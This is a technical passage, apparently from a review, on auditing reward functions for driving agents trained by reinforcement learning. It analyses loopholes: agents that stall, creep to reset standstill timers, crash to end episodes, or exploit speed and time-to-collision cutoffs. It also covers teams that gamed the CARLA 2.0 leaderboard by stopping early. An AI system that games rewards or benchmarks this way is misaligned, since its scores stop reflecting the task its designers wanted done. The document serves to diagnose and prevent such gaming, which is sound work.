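LeTS-Drive subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each 0.1 s step, and another 0.1 for each step in which the car accelerates or brakes. A collision at speed $v$, in m/s, subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$. On average, a successful 40 m drive takes 29.6 s and contains 18.2 such speed changes.

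- Arrival: $-29.6 - 1.82 = -31.42$
- Parked for 120 s: $-120$
- Crash halfway at the average speed of 1.35 m/s: $-15.71 - 1000(1.35^2 + 0.5) \approx -2{,}342$

This gives 25.1 arrivals per crash, $p = 0.962$ and 1.02 km per collision. Both the preprint and the journal version print the crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the speed-squared term. The correct value is −2,342, which fits the printed $p$ of 0.9617. With −515.71, $p$ would be 0.817 and the distance per collision would be 0.20 km.

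Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, favours driving at a crash rate 2,000 times as high as the one Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16 to 17-year-olds in the United States. The comparison is rough. The human figures count police-reported collisions per kilometre of ordinary driving, whereas a simulator also counts collisions that nobody would report, and the estimate for drunk drivers is the age group's rate multiplied by 37. Still, these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to close the gap.

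Solving the same equation for the collision penalty gives the penalty needed to require a chosen collision rate. To require the drunk teenager's rate of one collision in roughly 2,000 km, the reward of Isele et al. would need a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. LeTS-Drive would need a penalty of about 4.4 million for a crash at 1.35 m/s.

Training software can shrink penalties of this size by clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range. Knox lists clipping among the pitfalls of reward design. In his example, a collision earns −1,000,000 and an arrival earns +1. Clipping to the range −1 to 1 makes a collision subtract only as much as an arrival adds. The audit should therefore use the reward after any clipping.

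### Whether a large collision penalty stops learning

One objection is that such penalties make learning impossible. With a penalty of 180,000, driving scores better than parking only if the car crashes in fewer than one in 100,000 crossings. A beginner that crashes in one in ten will correctly learn not to drive, so it never gets the practice it needs. The concern is realistic, because the racing agents given a large fixed penalty for wall contact braked to a standstill.

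Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that the agent can begin with a reasonably good policy, or the designer can add shaping rewards openly and with care. They also argue that a penalty that suits a beginner is wrong for a better driver. As the agent improves, the penalty has to grow to have the same effect, but the definition of good driving should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They propose setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and gradually raising it to the true value.

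The reply separates the reward that defines good driving from the reward used early in training, and the audit applies to the first. Knox and colleagues did not test whether an agent can learn to drive well this way, and they list the question as future work. Until someone tests it, a designer who lowers the penalty to help the agent learn should report both the original and the lowered values.

### The eight checks

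The ranking and the indifference point are two of the audit's eight checks. In the journal version, failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The preprint by Knox and colleagues classed missing outcomes as a warning too.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
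| 2. Order of drives | Returns rank two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows too many crashes | All 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained agent shows bad behaviour that raises its return | No blatantly catastrophic case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | All 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
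| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Reward, discount factor, endings or step length not stated | 9 of 10 |

The fifth result depends on Knox and colleagues' own list of eight outcomes, which includes fuel use, vehicle wear and passenger experience. They call this exercise highly subjective. A reward for a narrow research task may leave out fuel for good reasons, so this result is weaker evidence about the surveyed papers than the returns are.

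The first check is difficult mostly because readers cannot tell the shaping from the goal. Eight of the ten closely studied rewards included shaping. None of those papers separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy, and only three reported returns. Without returns, readers cannot tell whether an agent that often crashed failed to maximise the reward or maximised a bad one.

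On the fourth check, Knox and colleagues suggest that designers had already removed the worst loopholes before publishing. If an agent drove in circles to collect progress reward, for example, its designer would notice and change the reward. The absence of blatant loopholes in published papers therefore doesn't show that first drafts of rewards are free of them. Knox and colleagues did find one subtler loophole, the pull towards the road centre that kept the rally agents of Jaritz et al. off the racing line. Later simulator studies have reported more serious cases, such as the Tartu agents that drove round a stop line.

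### What trial and error does to a reward

In trial-and-error design, the designer trains an agent, watches it drive, adjusts the reward and repeats. This removes visible faults, but it fits the reward to one algorithm, one training length and one set of roads. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 experts surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way. It also tests the method's effects in a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water.

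In one set of experiments, researchers trained agents on thousands of different rewards and measured how well each agent met the true goal, which was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward could be among the best with one discount factor or learning rate and among the worst with another, and the rankings of rewards were largely uncorrelated between settings.

In the other part of the study, 30 experts designed their own rewards for this task. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not solve the task. They tended to score how good each situation was and forget that the agent adds up the scores. The Town07 reward could have the same flaw, because it gives such a high score for every step near the goal.

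A grid world is weak evidence of how often this happens with cars, though a driving reward has more terms and is harder to think through. Knox and colleagues consider two uses of trial and error legitimate. A designer may use it to tune shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward. And if watching an agent reveals an outcome that the designer had forgotten, the designer should change the true reward to measure it.

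### Drives that test the cutoffs

The three basic drives barely test most cutoffs. To test a cutoff, a designer can write pairs of drives that differ in one respect and are easy for people to rank. Useful pairs include the same drive just inside and just outside the cutoff, a near miss and a pass with plenty of room, and a drive with and without a pointless stop.

An example reward adds 1 per metre of progress. It subtracts 0.5 for every 0.1 s step above 50 km/h, 0.5 for every step with a time to collision (TTC) below 3 s, and 100 for a collision. Each drive lasts 20 s.

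| Better drive | Return | Worse drive | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone | 272 | 51 km/h | 183 |
| 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone | 272 | 90 km/h | 400 |
| Following 30 m behind a car at 36 km/h | 200 | Closing from 30 m to 4 m with TTC at 3 s, then following | 226 |
| Slowing to 18 km/h behind a cyclist for 5 s, then passing 1.5 m away at 36 km/h | 175 | Passing 0.3 m away at 36 km/h | 200 |
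| 36 km/h on an empty road | 200 | The same with a 10 s stop | 100 |

The reward gets three of the five pairs wrong. The first pair is in the right order, but 2 km/h of speeding lowers the return almost as much as standing still for ten seconds. Speeding at 90 km/h still has the highest return in the table because the penalty is a step. The third and fourth pairs fail because no term measures distance to other road users. TTC doesn't help with the cyclist if the simulator calculates it only for road users directly in the car's path.

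The result for the last pair of drives depends on how the episode ends. On a fixed 200 m route with no time limit or discounting, the drive with the stop earns 200, the same as the drive without it.

On a fixed route, a reward that stays positive at low speed can give a slower drive a higher total. Under the formula of Toromanoff et al., a 1 km drive earns 1,200 at the desired 30 km/h but 1,800 at 10 km/h, because the slower car collects a smaller reward per step over three times as many steps. Their agent had no incentive to drive slowly, since its training drives continued until it made a mistake. The incentive would appear if an engineer reused the reward for drives that end at a destination.

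### Testing a trained agent

After training, the first plot should be a histogram of the agent's margin from each cutoff, since an average is not enough. For a speed limit, the margin is the car's speed minus the limit. The bins should be narrower than the normal scatter in the car's speed, and the histogram should leave out steps in which traffic ahead held the car back. For time to collision (TTC), it should include only steps in which the gap is closing.

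A cluster of values next to a cutoff is a reason to investigate, but traffic or coarse actions can also cause one. Running a driver model that doesn't optimize a reward, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, through the same scenes shows how much of the cluster comes from the scenes.

The stronger test is to move the cutoff and train again. For a step penalty of 0.5 and a speed scatter of 1 km/h, the best target speed is about 2.1 km/h below the cutoff, according to the earlier calculation. If the cutoff moves from 50 to 45 km/h, the peak of the histogram should move from about 47.9 to 42.9 km/h. If the peak does not move, something other than the cutoff determines the speed. Each setting needs several training runs, because runs with the same reward can also differ.

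Changing the cutoff without retraining changes the score but not the driving, because a trained agent no longer uses the reward. The exception is agents that receive the cutoff as an input, since a single training run can cover many values. The Tartu study used this approach to give each agent its own preferred lane position.

Everything except the reward has to stay the same between the agents being compared. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), for example, compared driving agents trained with three versions of a reward but the same network design and training data. It measured which parts of the scene the agents' networks attended to in 50 recorded scenarios. The same design could test for boundary behaviour by measuring how close the agents come to each cutoff in the reward instead.

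To test a single suspicious drive, Knox and colleagues suggest changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited drives. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

When a car passes a cyclist with 0.3 m to spare and the neighbouring lane is empty, the smallest correction is to move the path 1.2 m sideways at the same speed. The original and corrected drives both earn 200, so the reward does not distinguish between them and needs an added term for distance. If oncoming traffic forces the car to wait for five seconds, the corrected drive earns only 175, so the agent is rewarded more for the near miss. If the corrected drive had earned more than the original, the agent would have failed to find a better option, and changing the reward might not help. The corrected drive should be run in the simulator,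 because the car must be physically able to follow it and other road users may react differently to it.

A scripted driver can help show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the training method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used scripted policies this way with simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The study then tested two hand-written policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the reward itself allowed unnatural behaviour.

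The driving equivalent is to script a car that exploits a suspected cutoff and compare its return with that of a sensible scripted driver. This test would take little effort for the constant-TTC approach. It would show whether the complete reward, including terms the simple derivation left out, favours the manoeuvre, but not whether an agent would discover it.

Watching videos is a weaker check. In the same study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for humanoids (0.26). The study attributes this to quantities that are hard to see, such as force and speed. Half a second of TTC or 10 cm over a lane marking is just as hard to judge from a video, so reviewers also need the measurements.

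### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues found that the eight checks were the only general approach to validating rewards in the literature they reviewed, but considered them hard to carry out. For example, they argue that a search for loopholes is difficult because driving is too complex for anyone to verify manually that a reward encourages no undesired behaviour. They call for an automatic validation framework and suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenes.

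*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for new test environments that expose a bad reward and gave them to a simulated designer, who then corrected the reward. This recovered good rewards better than choosing scenes at random or by difficulty. One of the most useful scenes was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the agent to crash. A test set of only dense traffic would miss such a case.

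Scene generators usually search for crashes, but a crash alone does not show that the reward is wrong. The program also has to calculate the return of a safe alternative in the same scene. The reward is clearly at fault only if the crash has the higher return.

Newer work automates the comparison of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's. Without ties, it is

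$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. The five pairs in the table above give $(2 - 3)/5 = -0.2$.

Their driving example shows that the set must include risky drives, as well as drives whose outcome is certain, to detect excessive risk tolerance. Arrival earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, which is the correct order, so these three drives alone give a coefficient of 1. They then add a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, although most people would rather stay parked. The reward now matches people's preferences on five of six pairs, and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

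People may not need to rank many drives. In the grid world with food and water, scores based on 12 varied examples correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. But that task has only a few kinds of situation, and a driving reward with ten cutoffs would probably need at least one pair of drives for each cutoff. In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

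Designing a reward took a lot of work even with this help. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. Those six still changed the weights 44 times on average, while the others changed them 50 times. The groups were small, and individual results varied widely.

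Language models can now write and revise rewards, and some of these systems test a reward before training on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one called CARD, which stores earlier attempts and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. A driving team could keep a similar collection of ranked drives, add every exploit it finds, and test the reward on the whole set after each change. This would automate the second check and, with risky drives in the set, part of the third. It would not find loopholes that nobody has seen or thought of, so the team would still need to search for new scenes and test trained agents.

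## Penalties that end the episode, and agents that stop driving

A car that never moves rarely causes a crash, so if a reward penalizes crashes heavily, an agent that still drives badly can maximize its return by standing still. A heavy penalty for waiting can instead make it best to crash early. Comparing the undiscounted returns for crashing, staying parked and arriving catches some of these cases. Discounting changes the comparison because it shrinks a distant arrival bonus much more than a penalty in the next few seconds.

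### When standing still scores best

Suppose the reward subtracts 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. A car that stands still forever collects

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = -\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = -10$$

Suppose also that arriving is worth 20 and crashing −100, both counted from the moment the agent decides whether to set off. If it crashes with probability $q$, driving beats standing when

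$$20\,(1-q) - 100\,q > -10 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad q < \frac{30}{120} = 25\%$$

An untrained agent crashes in far more than 25% of drives, so standing still is its better choice. But an agent that stands still never gets the practice it needs to bring its crash risk below 25%. A trained agent that crashed in 1% of drives would earn 18.8 on average.

With a crash penalty of 1,000, driving has a higher expected return than standing still only if the crash risk is below 3%. Lowering the penalty to 10 makes driving the better choice at any crash risk, because a crash is then no worse than standing still forever.

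In practice, designers set the bonus's value at the destination, and its value at the start depends on how long the drive takes. In the next table, arriving earns 100, a collision subtracts 100, each 0.1 s step subtracts 0.1, and any crash happens halfway.

| Length of drive | Gain over standing if the car arrives | Loss against standing if it crashes | Crash risk below which driving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
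| 10 s | 40.3 | 54.5 | 43% |
| 20 s | 14.7 | 32.9 | 31% |
| 30 s | 5.4 | 19.9 | 21% |
| 60 s | 0.26 | 4.4 | 6% |

An agent can crash about once every 18 seconds of driving on the 10-second drive and still do better than a parked car, but only about once every 17 minutes on the 60-second drive. An agent trained on short routes may therefore stop driving when its designer moves it to long ones with the same reward. Even an agent that always arrives gains only 0.26 on the long route, a difference that random variation between drives can easily hide.

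### When a crash scores better than waiting

Now let the crash penalty be 5 instead of 100. Standing forever still costs 10, so a car that cannot get through does better to crash at once. Most blockages clear eventually, so what matters is how long the agent expects to wait. If the road clears after $n$ steps and the rest of the drive is then worth 20, waiting is worth

$$-10 + 30 \times 0.99^n$$

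This falls below −5 after 178 steps. An agent that expects to wait longer than 18 seconds earns more by crashing immediately.

A larger crash penalty doesn't always prevent this. At a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty for standing still forever adds up to 100, and a crash penalty of 50 fails once the expected wait exceeds 88 seconds, even though it is 500 times the per-step penalty. To rule out early crashes, the crash penalty has to be at least the per-step penalty divided by $1 - \gamma$, or, without discounting, the per-step penalty times the largest possible number of remaining steps.

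The highway-env documentation explains that it forbids negative rewards because an agent that sees no good way forward might cause a collision just to end the episode. If no reward is negative, ending the episode early can never increase the agent's total reward. But this rule also makes stalling easier, because a car that earns any reward while standing still could lose future reward by driving and crashing.

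There is little evidence that driving agents crash on purpose. That prediction comes from the formula, whereas several simulator studies have recorded agents standing still.

### What an ending really costs

A crash can lose an agent much more reward than the collision penalty alone. In the reward of Chen et al., for example, a collision subtracts 10, which a car at the desired speed earns in about 0.2 seconds. The car also loses the reward it would have earned if the episode had continued, which the next table adds up using a discount factor of 0.99.

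| Driving time left | Reward lost because the drive ends | Share of the total loss that comes from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 47 | 18% |
| 10 s | 311 | 3% |
| 30 s | 466 | 2% |

A competent agent that crashes with half a minute left loses more than 470, mostly in future reward, so it has much more reason to avoid collisions than the −10 penalty alone suggests. Even so, the audit by Knox and colleagues showed that this reward scores a drive that crashes halfway higher than a car that stays parked. Losing future reward discourages an agent from crashing when it could drive on safely, but it doesn't discourage a bad driver from setting off.

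Ending the episode takes away the agent's future reward, which is a useful penalty early in training. A beginner expects little future reward, so it loses little when its drive ends, and it loses more as it improves. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this effect and keep their explicit penalties small. Completing the whole route is worth 100, while a collision or a red-light violation subtracts only 1, and leaving the road subtracts nothing beyond ending the drive. They advise keeping terminal penalties small enough that the agent is not punished for starting to drive.

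Ending the episode no longer deters an agent that has no reward left to earn. Episodes in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents rewarded mainly for route completion drove aggressively there and paid less attention to collisions. They added a survival bonus of 0.4 for each of the 150 steps and scaled the progress reward down to 40 points in total, which gave the agent reward to lose until the end. Under this formula, a car that never moved would collect 60 of the 100 points, so the change also raised the reward for stalling. The trained agent still completed more than 90% of its routes.

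### Agents that stood still in simulators

In the best-described case, CARLA agents under the Roach reward waited at green lights. Jaeger and colleagues point out that waiting, unlike driving, carries no risk of a collision.

A rough calculation shows how rarely an agent must crash for driving to earn more than standing still. Suppose a light is red 80% of the time, and the agent earns 1 per step for standing at red, nothing for standing at green, and 1 per step for driving at the desired speed. Standing still forever averages 0.8 per step, a discounted return of about 80 at a discount factor of 0.99. Driving earns more only if the agent crashes less than once every 40 seconds, and with a collision penalty, crashes would have to be rarer still.

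This fits the timing, since Jaeger and colleagues show an agent standing at a green light after about 2 million of its 10 million training samples, when it was still a poor driver. In an example from the end of training, the car approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red light, but an agent that had learned to be careful at junctions would behave the same way. Training with shorter red phases would help to separate the two explanations, because the slowing should fade only if the first is right.

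The same reward produced the broader failure described earlier, in which agents trained with 1,024 samples per learning update (the mini-batch) instead of 256 got stuck not driving. A stationary car in its lane still earned the rewards for position and heading and lost only part of the speed reward. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so they risked ending the episode by straying 3.5 m from the planned lane.

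With the smaller mini-batch, agents trained on the same reward completed 86% of their routes on average. So agents can learn to drive under this reward, but standing still is a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a large change would make it better. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches average out the random variation that would otherwise push the agent out of this optimum, but they did not test this separately. They also found that raising Roach's learning rate 25-fold, with its other settings unchanged, cut the driving score from 22 to 2. They don't report whether that agent stood still, but the result is a reason not to blame the reward for every collapse.

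Training on a benchmark's own weights can create the same problem. To raise their nuPlan score, Jaeger and colleagues tried a reward that adds up progress, TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A parked car satisfies every term except progress, so it collects 11/16 (69%) of the available reward. This did little harm in nuPlan, because each episode starts with the car already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the reward made performance worse, which the team attributes to the local optimum of not driving.

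Some of the lowest speeds come from *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which compared rewards in a CARLA town. The paper proposed a reward that uses a vision-language model, a network that can compare an image of the scene with a written description such as "the car is about to crash". It tested this reward against 14 baselines, all trained with the same network design and settings for a million steps. In the table, SAC and PPO are two learning algorithms, and LORD is a reward that penalises scenes resembling a description of bad driving.

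| Reward | Average speed | Distance per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.37 km/h | 4.7 m |
| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.43 km/h | 14.8 m |
| ASAP-RL: progress, overtaking and safety | 1.25 km/h | 28.1 m |
| LORD | 0.17 km/h | 45.1 m |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 km/h | 1,783 m |
| DriveMind | 19.4 km/h | 2,083 m |

The two collision-only agents hardly moved, as expected from the formula for a reward without a progress term. The rewards of the two LORD agents differ mainly in the speed term, so comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on stalling. Adding the term raised the average speed a hundredfold. In a separate test, when Wasif and colleagues removed the part of their own reward that covers speed, lane position, heading and stability, the average speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h.

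ASAP-RL shows that a progress reward may not be enough to keep an agent driving. Its agent averaged 1.25 km/h over 28 metres, which doesn't support Wasif and colleagues' description of it as driving "aggressively yet unsafely". It may have stalled for the reason given in the 25% calculation, or the shared settings may have suited it badly.

A milder form of stalling is to drive slowly behind another vehicle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that adding a lane-centre reward to existing safety rewards can make an agent do this persistently. The survey gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a slow follower keeps its lane reward and seldom risks a collision.

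### Rules against stalling, and the cutoffs they add

When an agent stalls, designers usually add another rule. Each new rule has its own cutoff, and the easiest way to satisfy it may still be very poor driving.

| Rule | Least movement that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Episode ends after 90 s without exceeding 0.1 m/s | One 0.1 s step just above 0.1 m/s every 90 s, about 1 cm |
| Episode ends after 90 s below 1 km/h | One step just above 1 km/h every 90 s, about 3 cm |
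| Episode ends after 10 s below 1 km/h, with a penalty of 50 | The same 3 cm, every 10 s |
| Full lane reward from 2.5 m/s | Driving at 9 km/h everywhere |
| Episode ends if the car stands with no obstacle or red light ahead | None, if the car stands at an obstacle or a red light |

The first rule is from Jaeger et al., the second from Wasif et al., and the third from the Town07 reward. The fourth is the term that the Tartu team and Rowe et al. adapted from Gigaflow, and the last is from Toromanoff et al.

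Whether an agent benefits from creeping depends on what it would lose if the episode ended. Under a reward like Roach's, an agent standing at a red light is rewarded at every step, so it moves a few centimetres to keep the episode going. Under the reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a stationary car receives nothing and the standstill rule carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to creep and the rule mainly saves simulator time.

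With a step penalty, a standstill rule can make stalling more attractive. In the first example, standing forever gave a return of −10. If the episode ends after 10 seconds of standing, with no further penalty, the return is −6.3, and the crash risk below which driving is the better choice drops from 25% to 22%. Adding a penalty of 50 for the standstill raises that threshold to 37%. If the limit is 90 seconds instead of 10, discounting reduces the same penalty to 0.006 at the start, which is too small to deter the agent from stalling.

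The penalty matters more as the limit approaches, and ten seconds before the end it is worth 18. An agent that can tell how long it has been stationary should therefore wait for most of the allowed time and then move slightly. An agent without this information cannot time its movement as well. Jaeger and colleagues gave the time remaining to the critic, but not to the network that drives the car.

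Direct evidence of such creeping is hard to find, but the *DriveMind* comparison includes one suggestive result. RoboCLIP, another reward based on image and text, produced an agent that averaged 0.44 km/h and covered 146 m per drive, which implies drives of about 20 minutes. If the 90-second rule applied in those tests, the car must have repeatedly exceeded 1 km/h to keep its drives going. Wasif and colleagues publish no speed traces, so it is unclear whether the agent exploited the rule or the tests ran without it. A plot of speed and the standstill timer over time would show which.

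A bonus for movement can replace a standstill timer, but it also rewards motion that leads nowhere. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. Reaching the exit earns 500, a collision subtracts 100 and a crash subtracts 500. To discourage freezing, the reward adds the robot's speed and turning rate at every step, whichever way it moves. Another term rewards speed towards the exit.

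The paper argues that the terminal rewards are large enough for safety to clearly dominate. Over many steps, whether it does depends on the discount factor. If speed and turning rate add up to 1 per step, driving in circles forever is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, well below the 500 for escaping. At 0.999, it is worth 1,000, more than escaping. The bonus was meant to discourage freezing, and this loophole is inferred from the formula alone.

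The CARLA leaderboard penalises driving slowly relative to other traffic, and an agent can't avoid this penalty as easily with a token movement. The penalty may still be too weak to change which driver scores best. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a rule-based driver called PDM-Lite averaged 12.5 km/h and their own agent averaged 16.4 km/h. PDM-Lite committed 4.5 times as many minimum-speed infractions but had the higher driving score, 73 to 64. Jaeger and colleagues think driving slowly may have helped it avoid collisions.

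### Stopping early under the CARLA driving score

The driving score itself rewarded stopping in version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, because every infraction multiplied the score for a route by a factor below 1, such as 0.65 for hitting a static object. The official routes are long and contain about 90 difficult traffic scenarios each. Jaeger and colleagues simulated an agent that always completes the route and solves 84% of the scenarios, with its score multiplied by 0.65 for each failure. It failed about 14 times per route and averaged a driving score of 0.6 out of 100.

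The average can also be calculated directly. Each scenario multiplies the expected score by

$$0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.65 = 0.944$$

If the agent stops after $n$ scenarios, evenly spaced along the route, its expected driving score is

$$100 \times \frac{n}{90} \times 0.944^n$$

Each further scenario adds the same amount of route completion but also cuts the expected score by 5.6%. Going from 1 scenario to 2 doubles completion, which more than makes up for the cut, but going from 17 to 18 increases it by only 5.9%, which is slightly too little. The expected score is therefore highest, at 7.1, when the agent stops after 17 scenarios. This is more than twelve times the score for the whole route.

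Engineers who entered the competition found this out and wrote a rule into their software that made their agents stop. The agents had learned by imitating recorded driving, not from a reward, so this was specification gaming by the engineers rather than the agents. A reinforcement learning agent trained on this score would have the same incentive to stop.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, derived the best stopping distance for their entry. If infractions multiply the score by $I$ per kilometre on average, a car that completes a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres scores about

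$$100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

This is highest at a distance of $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, however long the route is. They estimated $I = 0.43$, which gives 1.18 km, but set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km because the infraction rate and route length were uncertain. On routes of about 10 km, stopping early gives a higher score whenever $I$ is below 0.907.

They also measured the effect on 20 long validation routes. Without early stopping, their agent completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96. With early stopping, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10. A version that had not trained on the validation town scored 1.08 without early stopping and 3.73 with it. Both agents drove no better with early stopping and scored higher only because they stopped sooner.

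The winner of the 2024 sensor track used the same method. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, stopped their car after a set distance, but only while the steering was nearly straight, so that it would not come to rest in a junction where others might hit it. They tried four distances on the official test server:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
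| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

Most of these scores come from one submission each. When Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100 m and 2,400 m versions three times each, the averages were 5.87 and 5.80, with standard deviations above 0.8, so the apparent advantage of 2,100 m was noise. The formula also gives almost the same score for stopping after 17 or 18 scenarios, so it predicts little difference near the best distance.

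Zimmerlin and colleagues also infer that every good entry stopped early, deliberately or not, because none completed more than about 18% of the routes. That inference is weaker, because getting stuck also lowers route completion. UniAD, an earlier driving system that they tested without early stopping, completed only 1.4% of the validation routes.

The organisers accepted the diagnosis. When CARLA announced version 2.1, in use since March 2025, it explained that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. The new version replaces the product of factors with

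$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient for its severity. CARLA sets the coefficient at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. The announcement calls the new penalty linear, but only the denominator is.

If failures occur at a steady rate, route completion and the sum in the denominator both grow in proportion to distance. The score then has the form $x/(1+ax)$, which always increases with $x$, so driving further never lowers it. The next table applies both versions to the agent that fails 16% of its scenarios, with a coefficient of 0.6 per failure.

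| Stops after | Expected score, version 2.0 | Expected score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 scenarios | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 17 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| 45 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 90 (whole route) | 0.6 | 10.9 |

Under the new score, an agent does best by finishing the route, but the second half adds only 0.6 points. That is less than the variation between repeated submissions of the same agent under the old score.

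The new formula removes the gain from stopping at a distance fixed in advance, but an agent could still gain by counting its failures and using the count to decide when to stop. Suppose the same agent has been lucky and failed only once in its first 30 scenarios. If it stops there, it scores $33.3 / 1.6 = 20.8$. If it drives on and fails at its usual rate, it can expect about 14. Under version 2.1, the first few failures lower the score the most, so an agent with a good record has the most to lose by continuing. No published entry appears to have used this strategy.

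Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, which bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions. At a steady infraction rate, the penalty then stays the same over the whole route, and the score rises in proportion to the distance driven.

The minimum-speed penalty in version 2.1 also adds a small cutoff. CARLA applies it each time the car completes a quarter of the route, with a coefficient of up to 0.4. A car that is slow enough for the full penalty every time, but commits no other infraction, gets four penalties if it finishes and scores $100/2.6 = 38$. If it stops just before the finish, it gets only three and scores about $100/2.2 = 45$.

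*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports results under the new formula without early stopping. On the 20 validation routes, TransFuser++, the driving system that Zimmerlin and colleagues had used, completed 39% of the distance and scored 4.4. The paper's own version, which adds a collision warning signal, completed 42% and scored 5.1, so the system that drove farther also scored higher. The tests used the validation routes because the official test server was inactive. For the same reason, there are no new official entries to show whether competitors still stop early.

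## Changing the terms: what each repair fixes and what it leaves open

When a test exposes a bad cutoff, the designer can often change that one term and keep the rest of the reward. Small repairs are easy to check, but many only shift which behaviour earns the most reward. The repairs below range from changing a single number to replacing the whole sum of reward terms. The speed examples use the same car as before, which can reach 70 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit and earns 1/50 per step for each km/h.

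### Starting the penalty before the limit

The smallest repair adds a safety margin $m$, so that the penalty begins before the real limit $c$:

$$r = -k \ \text{ if } x > c - m, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

With a step penalty of 0.5 and a speed scatter of 1 km/h, the agent aims 2.1 km/h below the point where the penalty starts. Moving that point from 50 to 49 km/h cuts the share of time steps above the legal limit from 1.6% to less than 0.1%, but the car drives 2% slower.

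With a margin added, the agent still drives as close to the cutoff as its control allows, so the margin helps only if driving at the new cutoff is acceptable. In a 3.5 m lane, narrowing the penalty-free zone from 2 m to 0.85 m either side of the lane centre keeps a 1.8 m wide car inside its markings. The car still cuts corners, but it shortens its path by 1.3 m per right-angle bend instead of 3.1 m and stays out of the oncoming lane. A margin helps much less with time-to-collision (TTC), because a higher cutoff only slows the approach and the car ends up just as close.

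### Replacing a step with a slope, or using both

A hinge penalty steeper than the progress reward removes the incentive to drive at top speed once the car is over the limit. With a quadratic penalty, the speed that earns the most reward is still slightly above the limit. But under the hinge penalty, an agent that can't hold a steady speed has little reason to keep a margin below the limit, as the earlier noise calculation showed.

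Adding the two shapes together fixes both problems:

$$r = -p - k\,\frac{v-50}{50} \ \text{ if } v > 50, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

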